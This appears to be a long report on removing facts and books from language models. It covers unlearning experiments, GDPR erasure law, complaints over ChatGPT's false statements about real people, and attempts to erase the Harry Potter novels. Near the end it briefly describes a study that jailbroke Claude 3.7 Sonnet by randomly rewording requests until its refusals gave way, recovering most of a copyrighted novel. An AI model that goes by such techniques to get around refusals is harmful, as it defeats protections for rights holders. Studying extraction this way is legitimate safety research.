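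These comparisons are sensitive to the settings. When the researchers tried to remove the rarest 15% of facts with gradient ascent, doubling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) lowered the score on those facts from 0.941 to 0.021. The score on other facts also fell, to 0.038, so the model had lost nearly all the facts.

The comparison between rare and popular facts also can't separate the effect of popularity from the effect of learning a fact before or during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and only 0.051 on the rarest 15%. Fine-tuning therefore taught it most of the rare facts from scratch, while it already knew many of the popular ones. The original model knew so few of the rare facts that a developer asked to delete them would have had almost nothing to remove.

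### Counting documents instead of page views

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, avoided these proxies by counting how often two names occur within 200 tokens of each other in OLMo-7B's training data. They then tried to remove rare and frequent facts about capitals, book authors and other subjects. The frequent group was at least 100 times as common as the rare one.

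For the same damage to its other abilities, the model kept more of its correct answers about frequent facts than about rare ones. Where the model stopped giving the right answer, it could still identify that answer as correct. Its score on judging whether a stated answer was true stayed at 99% or higher for frequent facts and fell further for rare ones.

They also ran a controlled version, training small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. Gradient ascent on questions about people's employers pushed the smallest model's score on those questions below 20% for both groups. But when the model was given the start of a biography to complete, its accuracy was about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models.

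This is better evidence that appearing more often in training makes a fact harder to remove, because Krishnan and colleagues set the frequencies themselves. It also suggests testing with more than direct questions, which made the two groups of facts appear equally forgotten. Only the other prompt revealed what was left. Rare facts may also look easier to remove than they are. Calderon and colleagues found that large models store many rare facts that they often fail to recall, so a small disturbance might stop a model from giving the answer without removing the fact.

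*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the difference between unlearning rare facts and well-known ones. In its experiments, models that had relied more on memorizing individual examples forgot them faster. What a model learns about a single example is less connected to the rest of its training data, so a small change to the weights can undo it. The experiments used noisy inputs rather than facts of different popularity, so the link to well-known facts is only suggestive.

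### Facts that other facts imply

A model may fail every direct question about a fact and still contain enough information to infer it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 200 facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning made the model unsure of this, raising its entropy from 0.252 to 1.127. Entropy measures uncertainty and runs from 0 to about 1.58 for a question with three possible answers. But the model remained fairly confident that B+H is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A second language model, given only those remaining facts, inferred that B+H created the building.

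The inference is only a good guess, since a company can own buildings by many architects. The judge therefore rated how strongly the remaining facts supported each target, from 0 to 5. Wei, Niu and colleagues defined a method's effectiveness as the relative drop in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 gives 0.6. They also calculated effectiveness from the target fact alone. In one setup, NPO's effectiveness on Llama was 0.690 when calculated from the target fact alone and 0.585 when the judge had the related facts.

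In more than half of the setups, including related facts lowered the score by over 30%. Some of these percentages are large only because the method hardly worked in the first place, as when one score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. The methods that best prevented inference often did so by damaging much of the model's knowledge of neighboring facts. One scored 0.904 on Llama, but the model gave the same answers as before on only 17.5% of the neighboring facts.

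Well-known facts probably have more related facts around them, which would make them easier to recover, but the study didn't sort its targets by popularity.

Whether recovery counts as a failure depends on the goal. A model retrained without the pages that name the architect could make the same guess, so a method meant to match retraining should keep the two facts about Brookfield. Making the target unavailable would require removing at least one of them as well.

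### Removing the supporting facts

In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They used facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is their father or that Molly is their mother.

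Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. It prompts the model about related people and reads its intermediate layers for names that don't appear in its answers. It then selects a minimum cut, which is the lowest-weight set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method favors removing facts with lower confidence. In the Weasley example, the developer can remove one fact about Arthur and one about Molly instead of all four.

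The table shows the results for NPO. The first score for each model measures how much unlearning weakened the chains, and the second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen, chains weakened | Qwen, nearby facts | Gemma, chains weakened | Gemma, nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
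| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Removing all the supporting facts destroyed Gemma's knowledge of nearby facts and reduced its score on a reasoning test from 0.814 to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left more of the chains usable. In Qwen, removing only the targets was enough to weaken many chains, perhaps because unlearning also disturbed nearby facts. With LoRA, the chains became slightly stronger instead.

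The search also misses chains. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the novels. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average score on Qwen across five unlearning methods fell from 0.991 to 0.729. Even a perfect cut requires the model to forget who Ron's father is, a fact nobody asked to remove.

### Paraphrases and mixed passages

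The wording of the training text also affects removal, and paraphrases helped fairly consistently in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. Models trained on three paraphrases of each fact did at least as well as those trained on one description in 44 of 48 comparisons, which covered three language models, two sets of facts about invented people and several unlearning methods.

The paraphrase experiment and the study by Krishnan and colleagues compare different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. In the paraphrase experiment, every fact in the model had three descriptions, including the facts to keep. Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent facts within the same model, and found that facts with ten times as many varied biographies were harder to remove. Varied wording throughout the training data may therefore help unlearning, even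 if extra support for one fact makes that fact harder to remove.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) found that unlearning was harder when the retained data included reworded versions of the forget set. A developer who finds a publisher's article but misses the rewritten copies would face this difficulty.

It is hard to remove one fact from a model without losing others from the same passage. In another experiment, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* used short biographies that combined a person's birth year, job and family. It scored selectivity on a scale where 0.5 means that the model loses the target facts and the others at the same rate. With gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, the score was 0.50 when the targets were scattered facts from these biographies. It rose to 0.56 when the targets were all the facts about certain people, and to 0.61 when each passage stated its facts in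 separate sentences.

The paper suggests that before training a model, developers separate the surrounding text from facts that people may later want removed. This is practical for a company fine-tuning a model on its own records, but much less so for web pages, because the developer would have to predict which facts people will want removed. Celebrities, for example, may disagree about whether a model should forget the family details on their Wikipedia pages.

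## Erasure requests from private individuals and public figures

Suppose two people ask a developer to make its language model forget something. One is a private person whose home address appears on a few web pages, and the other is a politician whose bribery conviction appears on many thousands. The experiments with rare and well-known facts suggest that deleting pages from the training data could work for the private person but would do almost nothing for the politician. European privacy law also tends to favor the private person, but it does so by weighing the harm to the person against the public's interest in the information, regardless of how many pages contain it.

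### Article 17 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 17 gives people a right to have an organization erase their personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, on any of these grounds:

- the organization no longer needs the data for its original purpose
- the person has withdrawn consent, and there is no other legal basis for using the data
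- the person objects, and the organization has no overriding reason to continue
- the organization used the data unlawfully
- another law requires erasure
- the organization collected the data from a child through an online service.

An organization can refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or a legal claim. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

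Developers who collect web pages rarely have the consent of the people named on them. Private companies often rely on "legitimate interest" instead, according to *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The company must pursue a legitimate aim, need the personal data for it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. Anyone can then object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons that override the objection. Objecting is probably the most promising route to erasure for most people whose data is in a model's training set.

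### How a public role counts

In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that he could have Google remove the links from results for his name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online. The judges held that a person's privacy normally outweighs both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding such a page by searching for that person's name. They allowed exceptions, notably when the person has a role in public life.

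In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people in the investment business wanted Google to remove links to critical articles they said were false. The court held that people with a public role must tolerate more scrutiny, but that freedom of expression doesn't justify keeping a link to a page if a significant part of it is plainly inaccurate. The person making the request has to provide evidence of the inaccuracy but doesn't need to win a court case first, and Google doesn't have to investigate the facts itself.

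Under these rulings, the politician would have little chance of removing links to accurate reports of a recent conviction, but a good chance if court records showed there had been no conviction. The private person would probably succeed in removing links to their address, even if it is accurate, because the public seldom needs to know it.

Google's decisions on erasure requests roughly follow the distinction between private and public information. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a study of requests to Google which found that private individuals made 84% of them. Google approved between 48.2% and 96.8% of requests in sensitive categories such as addresses, crime and sexual orientation, compared with 3.4% to 34.4% in categories such as political or professional information and wrongdoing.

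### From a search link to a model

A search engine keeps an index that connects words to pages, so it can remove one page from the results for one name. A language model has no index entry to remove. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the EDPB's draft, argues that this weakens the comparison between search engines and models. A search engine can undo the harm to one person on request, and anyone can check that it has, but a developer can only filter what the model writes.

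Removing a search result also hides information without destroying it, so the contrast is a little too sharp. The auction notices stayed online, and people could still find them by searching for something other than the name. The bigger difference is reliability, because a search engine has to block a known web address for a known query, while a filter has to recognize the fact however the user asks for it and the model words the answer.

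Regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that a model's weights contain statistical relationships between tokens, not personal data. If they are right, a person could demand changes to the training collection or to a chatbot's answers, but would have no right to erasure from the weights. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (2025) takes the opposite position in its title.

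The EDPB took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024, concluding that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely to reveal personal data from its training, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary use. The opinion also lists measures that regulators can impose when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, from erasing part of the dataset to erasing the model.

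This test fits the experimental evidence better than a general rule about weights would. Judging by the Hubble biographies, a model might hold personal data about someone whose details appear many times in its training data and none about someone who appears on a single page. The result also depends on which prompts a regulator considers realistic.

The 2026 draft guidelines focus on keeping data out. They recommend that developers set precise criteria for what to collect, skip websites that mainly contain certain kinds of personal data, filter what remains, and limit memorization during later development. They also suggest using reliable sources and recording when the data were collected, to improve accuracy. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, under the draft, developers should also let people opt out before collection. An early opt-out could help the private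 person a great deal if it also covers copies of the page and the person knows the developer exists. The consultation on the draft ended on October 30, 2026, and the text may still change.

Privacy World objects that the draft lets output filters count in a developer's favor when regulators weigh the developer's interests against people's rights. It argues that filters don't reduce the intrusion, because the data stay in the weights. But much of the harm to a person comes from other people learning the information, so a filter that usually prevents this does reduce the harm. Regulators should decide how much credit to give a filter based on how often it fails.

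The objection has more force for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing without a special justification. The draft borrows a court ruling that gave search engines some leeway over data they collect unintentionally. Jameson, in *Mind the gap* (2026), lists four conditions for extending it to developers:

- the processing resembles that of a search engine
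- the developer didn't intend to collect the sensitive data
- it was genuinely hard to tell beforehand whether the collection would include them
- the developer takes measures to prevent their spread.

The last condition is the difficult one for a model that has memorized somebody's diagnosis.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters more than most regulators because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary, separate from formal investigations, and intended to influence products before they launch. The report's observations on AI include sections on the right to object and on collecting less data, but none on erasure.

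The commission has had some success with prevention. Its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (December 4, 2026) reports that several companies that had planned to train models on private messages accessible to users' AI agents have now promised not to. Private messages contain many facts that appear nowhere else, about people who may not know that an agent has read the messages. Keeping such text out of training is much simpler than trying to remove its effect from a model afterwards.

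### A proposed exemption for AI

The EU may soon make it easier for developers to use personal data. On October 21, 2026, its member states approved a new GDPR article, 88bis, in the Council, where their governments vote on laws. The only account of the article used here is *AI* (2026) by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that opposes it. *AI* describes the article as creating a general assumption that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". The Council added a reference to the existing right to object, but noyb considers this addition meaningless because that right would apply anyway.

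Any effect on erasure would probably be indirect. People could still object and ask for erasure on that basis, but it might be harder to show that their interests outweigh the company's if the law assumes the opposite. It would also be harder to argue that the developer used the data unlawfully. The politician has little to lose, since the public interest already weighs against the request. The private person might lose more, because the balance usually favors them. The Council's vote doesn't change the law by itself, as the European Parliament also has to agree.

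### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

noyb has filed two complaints over false statements by ChatGPT. It brought the first in Austria on April 29, 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure, who turned out to be its founder, Max Schrems, as Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Schrems that it couldn't prevent this, and didn't disclose what data had led to the error.

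OpenAI's one option was to block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. But blocking every question that contains Schrems's name would also hide accurate information about his work. That is a poor solution for a public figure, because people have good reason to ask other questions about him.

The case has moved slowly. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement. In September 2024 it decided that the case was not for Austria alone to handle, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish commission. In December 2025 the log still listed the case as pending, with no later entry.

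The second, more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* notes that the story included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children.

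noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on March 20, 2025. It asked for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate such errors. The Irish commission has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, with the latest update dated June 30, 2025.

Both complaints rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and the first also concerns the right to find out what data a company holds. A decision in either case might therefore not settle what Article 17 requires of a developer whose model has memorized something true.

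ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. If that is right, the new answer is weak evidence that the model itself has changed, and the same model without search might still generate a false claim that he committed a crime.

### What developers do with requests

Developers can delete stored data, keep data out of future training, or prevent a model from giving certain answers. Their firmest promises are about deleting users' own data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) commits the company to removing deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for chats that a user allowed OpenAI to train on and that it has already separated from the account. For false statements about a person, OpenAI offers only to consider a correction or removal,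 based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

Data from the web are harder to trace to an individual. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, says in its guidance on privacy requests that it doesn't link personal data in its training collection to specific people, which limits its ability to find everything about a person who makes a request. Searching for a rare name or an exact address should still be possible in principle, as it was in the experiments on copied text. It is harder to find pages that refer to someone only by a job title or nickname, and to exclude pages about other people with the same name. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* also warns that rights over the training data are limited and that acting on them can be complex.

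Developers mostly use general filters to keep personal data out of future models. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes excluding known sites that compile personal data, removing duplicates, and using a custom tool to mask personal information in what remains. These filters also protect people who never make a request, and they should work best on standard items such as phone numbers. A sentence about somebody's divorce is much harder to recognize as private, particularly when the data also contains thousands of legitimate articles about politicians' divorces.

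Most requests concern the chatbot's answers. OpenAI asks for proof of identity, the details that appeared, links to the chats, and reasons for removal. It then considers the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, its accuracy, the harm it causes, and the public interest. It is more likely to remove details about someone's health or childhood than information about their public duties. OpenAI relies on the evidence in the request and doesn't investigate disputed facts itself, much as the court allowed Google to do.

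OpenAI's instructions don't mention deleting pages from the training collection or retraining. A later model could therefore learn the same fact from the same pages, and the company would have to keep the block in place for each new version.

Anthropic also asks for the prompt and a screenshot of the answer, and may refuse a request if the public has an interest in the information. Google has a similar procedure for its Gemini chatbot. In an earlier version of its privacy notice, Google (2024) told users that they may have a right to object to the use of their data or to have inaccurate answers corrected, and let them report an answer directly from the chat. The current *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) still has a section on such requests.

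This approach makes sense for a single harmful answer but works less well for someone who wants to know everything a model could reveal about them. They would have to think of the right prompts, and each screenshot shows only one of the answers the model might give.

Blocking an answer also requires control over what the chatbot finds online. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested how well AI systems could compile profiles of scholars with extensive public records, given only a full name and main affiliation. Without web search, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, returned an average of about four facts per person, and human checkers accepted none of them. With search, it returned about eight, and the checkers accepted 71%. An agent built for the task found about 70, of which they accepted 92%. The checkers accepted a fact only if it was true and explicitly associated with the scholar, so their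 rejections don't prove that GPT-4o had no information about these people without search. If a person's address is still online, removing it from the model would do little to stop an agent from finding it.

### Measuring which facts a model connects with a name

Staufer developed a test of what a model has learned about a particular person. It uses Wikidata, the public database that also supplied facts for the unlearning benchmarks. Staufer wrote sentence templates for 243 properties of people, such as occupation, spouse and criminal convictions. The test fills a template with the person's name and the true value, then with the same name and 100 other values, and checks whether the model favors the true one.

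Simply comparing probabilities would be misleading, because a model might name London as anyone's birthplace. Staufer therefore compares the real name with a generic subject, such as "this person", and subtracts the same comparison for similar-looking names. With the settings in the paper, the generic subject cancels out, which leaves

score = average loss with similar names − loss with the real name

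Suppose the model gives Leeds a probability of 8% as Jane Doe's birthplace and 2% as the birthplace for similar names. The score for Leeds is ln(0.08 / 0.02), or about 1.39. If London gets 20% for Jane Doe and 25% for the similar names, its score is ln(0.20 / 0.25), or about −0.22. Leeds therefore ranks first, even though the model would be more likely to answer London.

Staufer tested facts about 200 people, half well known and half less so, judged by their Wikipedia page views, the length of their articles and the number of languages the articles appear in. The questions covered occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, each in 11 wordings. The table shows the average rate at which the true value ranked first and the number of lesser-known people for whom it never ranked first.

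| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

All three models connected more facts with the well-known people, but fame wasn't the only influence. Mistral Small did worse than Llama 3.1 8B despite being three times as large, possibly because its developers had filtered or deduplicated the training data more thoroughly. Larger models didn't always link more facts to a name, but when they ranked the true value first, it was usually further ahead of the alternatives.

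The rates also depend heavily on how consistent the model must be across different wordings. Staufer's main measure gives higher scores to facts that the model ranks first consistently. When a single successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every property in Llama 3.1 8B. Staufer suggests that this looser standard may be closer to the legal one, since the GDPR considers what somebody could retrieve by reasonably likely means. A determined person can easily try 11 wordings. But more wordings also give the model more chances to rank the true value first by luck.

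A developer could use the method to turn a request about a name into a list of facts to unlearn. The test requires the true values, which the person making the request can usually supply. The same ranking might also detect false associations, for example if "murder" ranked well above every other crime as a possible conviction for Holmen. But Staufer didn't test this, and a high rank wouldn't show which document, if any, was responsible.

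Everyone in the study has a Wikidata entry, so even the lesser-known half are far more visible than most people who might ask for an address to be removed. Birthplace, language and citizenship are also easier to guess from a name than a house number. Comparing the real name with similar ones should reduce the effect of such guesses, but Staufer's examples of similar names, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe, may not carry the same cultural clues. The results support a link between fame and memorization, but they don't show how much personal information a model can reproduce about private individuals.

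### Private people with many pages, famous people with one

A person's public role and a fact's support often go together, but they can come apart in either direction.

| Information | Pages that state it | Public interest in keeping it | Effect of deleting one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person's address | 1 | Weak | Removes whatever the model learned from it |
| Private person's embarrassing viral video | Thousands | Usually weak | Almost none |
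| Politician's home address | 1 | Usually weak | Removes whatever the model learned from it |
| Politician's bribery conviction | Thousands | Strong | Almost none |
| Invented murder conviction | 0 | None | There is no page to delete |

The hardest case for a developer is a private person in a viral video, who may have a strong legal claim but whose story is as widely documented as a politician's. Costeja González is in a similar position. His court victory made his old debts famous, so a model can now learn about them from the many discussions of the ruling, and deleting the newspaper's notices would make no difference. Holmen's complaint may have a similar effect. News reports now mention a false accusation of murder against him in order to deny it, and a model that learned to link his name with the murder but didn't learn the denial could repeat the accusation.

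Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information, can also make a rare fact common. If 50 of their sites list the same address, it has a support of 50 even if the person has never been in the news. A model is more likely to reproduce the address when the sites arrange the person's details in the same order, because the listing then resembles the repeated biographies that the Hubble models completed so well. Excluding data broker sites before training, as OpenAI says it does with known ones, is probably more effective than handling requests page by page.

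A politician may appear on a million pages, only one of which gives a home address. The number of pages about a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to remove a particular fact about them. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may have information about people whose information appears many times online, such as public figures. This is reasonable as a general rule, but it doesn't show which details about a person the model can produce. Schrems's birth date may be a rarely published detail of this kind, since thousands of articles discuss his lawsuits and most have no reason to mention his birthday.

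Several people can share a name, so deleting every page that contains a common one would remove information about strangers, and filtering the name would block answers about all of them. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write the name David Mayer, which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. Proof of identity shows who is making a request, but it doesn't help a filter distinguish between people named David Mayer. Adding a job or home town to the prompt should identify the person more precisely, but an audit that does this could also miss more of what the model has learned, because adding true facts about the person lowered the measured rates in every model in Staufer's tests.

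A model can also form a false connection from accurate documents. heise online mentions a longtime court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal, apparently confusing the journalist with the subjects of the articles. Each article might correctly name its author and the defendant, so there is no false page to correct. If there are hundreds of articles, deleting one would hardly weaken the connection between the reporter's name and the crimes. Deleting all of them would also remove the journalist's work from the collection, which the journalist surely doesn't want.

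There may have been no document behind the accusation against Holmen. The model could have learned his home town from a web page and generated the rest from a common kind of crime story. Deleting that page would remove one of the few true details without preventing the false accusation. Nor would deletion prevent the model from giving a birth date that appears nowhere in the training data. A retrained model could produce these errors as easily as the original, so the useful remedies are to train the model to state that it lacks the information, give it access to a reliable source, or block the false answer.

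## Requests to remove the Harry Potter books

The seven Harry Potter novels are easy to identify, and J.K. Rowling's publishers could supply the exact text if they wanted a developer to remove them from a model. But reviews, school essays, film pages and a very detailed fan wiki also describe the story, so a model that never trained on the novels could still learn a great deal about Harry from the rest of the web.

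Copyright law makes a similar distinction, protecting an author's expression but not facts. The distinction is less clear in fiction, where the author invented the "facts". In 2008, a New York judge blocked publication of the Harry Potter Lexicon, an unauthorized encyclopedia, partly because it copied too much of Rowling's wording. The judge also accepted that invented details can be protected expression. Anyone may mention that Ron Weasley has a sister named Ginny, but publishing a book of thousands of such details is legally riskier.

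### The 2023 attempt to erase the series

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove all familiarity with the series from a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights. They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels. Tokens that became more likely in this "reinforced" copy were probably particular to the series, so they lowered the scores of those tokens:

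generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

The scores are the numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that after some sentence the original model gives "Ron" a score of 5 and "home" a score of 4, while the reinforced copy gives them 8 and 4. With α at 1, "Ron" drops to 2 and "home" stays at 4, so "home" becomes the more likely continuation. Eldan and Russinovich also swapped distinctive names for generic ones. They then trained the original model on the novels' text with these generic continuations as the correct answers.

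In the altered model's output, Harry's two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". Ron and Hermione went to a park to play basketball, rather than to the Gryffindor common room as in the original model's output.

A model retrained without the novels probably wouldn't answer like this, because thousands of other pages name Harry's friends. Some of the altered model's answers also made false claims about real people. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), a survey of unlearning, quotes replies in which the model denied that Rowling wrote the series and credited *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty.

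The model also remained familiar with the series. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) got it to mention Harry Potter repeatedly in fewer than a dozen trials. In one, the model correctly linked the word "muggle" to the series but named Terry Pratchett as its author. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that questions in Russian easily elicited correct facts about Harry, including Rowling's authorship. The same paper used a search program to find an odd string of words that made a model produce Dumbledore's line about our choices showing what we truly are. Many quotation sites include that line, so a model could have learned it without the novels.

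### Forgetting the novels and keeping the wiki

Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) built the missing distinction into *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning. One of its two tests uses the novels as the text to forget and pages from the Harry Potter fan wiki as the text to keep. They took a model that had not originally been trained on the novels, trained it further on both the novels and the wiki pages, and trained a comparison model on the wiki pages alone. The table gives word-overlap scores from 0 to 100.

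| Model | Continuing the novels' text | Questions about the novels | Questions about the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and wiki | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained on wiki only | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| After gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the novels in its training data, the model could no longer recite them, but it kept about half of its score on questions about their contents. It could still draw on what it had learned from the wiki and whatever the base model had learned from the web. Gradient ascent removed everything, including what the model had learned from the wiki.

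Shi and colleagues also tried Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 method, which reduced recitation almost to the level of the wiki-only model but left most of the answers about the novels intact. That result is closer to what a copyright holder needs than to Eldan and Russinovich's goal.

### How much of the first book a model can recite

The *MUSE* researchers deliberately trained their model on the novels, so their results don't show how much of the text an ordinary model retains. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, then repeated this throughout the book. For 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the probability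 was at least one half.

The comparable figure was 4.4% for the largest model in Meta's first Llama family, which is almost the same size but was trained on far less text. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.13%. So neither the model's size nor a book's presence in the training data is enough to explain the result. The most likely reason is repetition, as in the Hubble experiments, though nobody outside Meta can count the copies.

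The repeated text probably includes complete copies of the novel as well as quotations. Fans repeatedly quote a few favorite lines, which would help a model reproduce those lines but not the passages between them. Quotations alone could hardly account for 42% of a novel. In a later test, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got the model to generate nearly the whole book, almost word for word, from the first few tokens of the first chapter.

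The same research group next tested commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against reciting books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots from 2025 an opening passage and then kept asking for more. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, counting only long stretches that nearly matched the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but produced 95.8% after a jailbreak in which a program randomly altered the request until a version got through. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after 4.0%.

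The settings differed between models, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them. The result for GPT-4.1 is especially hard to interpret, because a model that refuses to continue may still have the rest of the book in its weights. Claude had looked safe, but a jailbreak that changed the wording of the request showed that its weights contained text it had not produced before.

### Switching off the novels

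Ghosal and colleagues tested their removable neurons on the Harry Potter novels as well as on Wikipedia. They trained a billion-weight model on 3.8 billion tokens from C4 pages and all seven novels. A program sorted the C4 pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning, and the novels formed one more cluster with its own removable neurons. They also trained a second model of the same size on the C4 pages alone.

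With the books' sinks off, the first model predicted their text about as badly as the second. It also did no better than the second on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about the books. Given the opening words about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, it continued with a city council meeting. With the sinks on, its continuation mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which was in the prompt.

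They also attacked the model with its sinks off in two ways. First, they searched for prompts that would draw out the books' text, and had no more success than with the model trained without the books. Second, they trained each model on part of the novels and measured its loss on another part. A standard model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten training steps, which suggests the text had never been removed. The model with its sinks off learned at the same pace as the one that had never trained on the novels.

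This is the best result anyone has had with these books, but it comes from a very small collection. The main *Olmo 3* collection has about 1,500 times as many tokens. The comparison model had few other pages about Harry to learn from, so matching it mostly meant knowing very little about him. Ghosal and colleagues call the experiment topic-level unlearning, but the source they switched off contained only the novels, and any fan pages in C4 belonged to other clusters. In a commercial model's training collection, those other clusters would contain an enormous amount about Harry Potter. The model should therefore still discuss Hogwarts with the novels switched off, and a continuation about a city council would suggest that the method had removed too much.

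### Whether the model itself is a copy

A publisher's legal position depends partly on whether a model that can recite a book already contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that if it does, creating the model is an act of copying, and so is downloading its weights to another server, even if nobody prompts the model for the text.

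On November 11, 2025, a court in Munich found that fixing song lyrics in a model is already a reproduction, separate from any that appears in an answer, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The case concerned the models 4 and 4o, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. EU law has an exception that lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In the court's view, as summarized in Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the exception allows training but not memorization.

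The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six compositions. Conventus Law reports that Suno argued its weights couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. The judges rejected this argument because GEMA had claimed only that the model held these six works, and because research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data. They also didn't require an exact copy. They held that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Suno can appeal the ruling.

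Other courts and scholars disagree. An English court ruled in 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, argues that the Munich court treated statistical patterns as if they were stored copies. No American court had faced the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. They predict that American courts will look at what a model does and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though the prediction would not help a developer whose model can generate almost an entire novel from its first few words.

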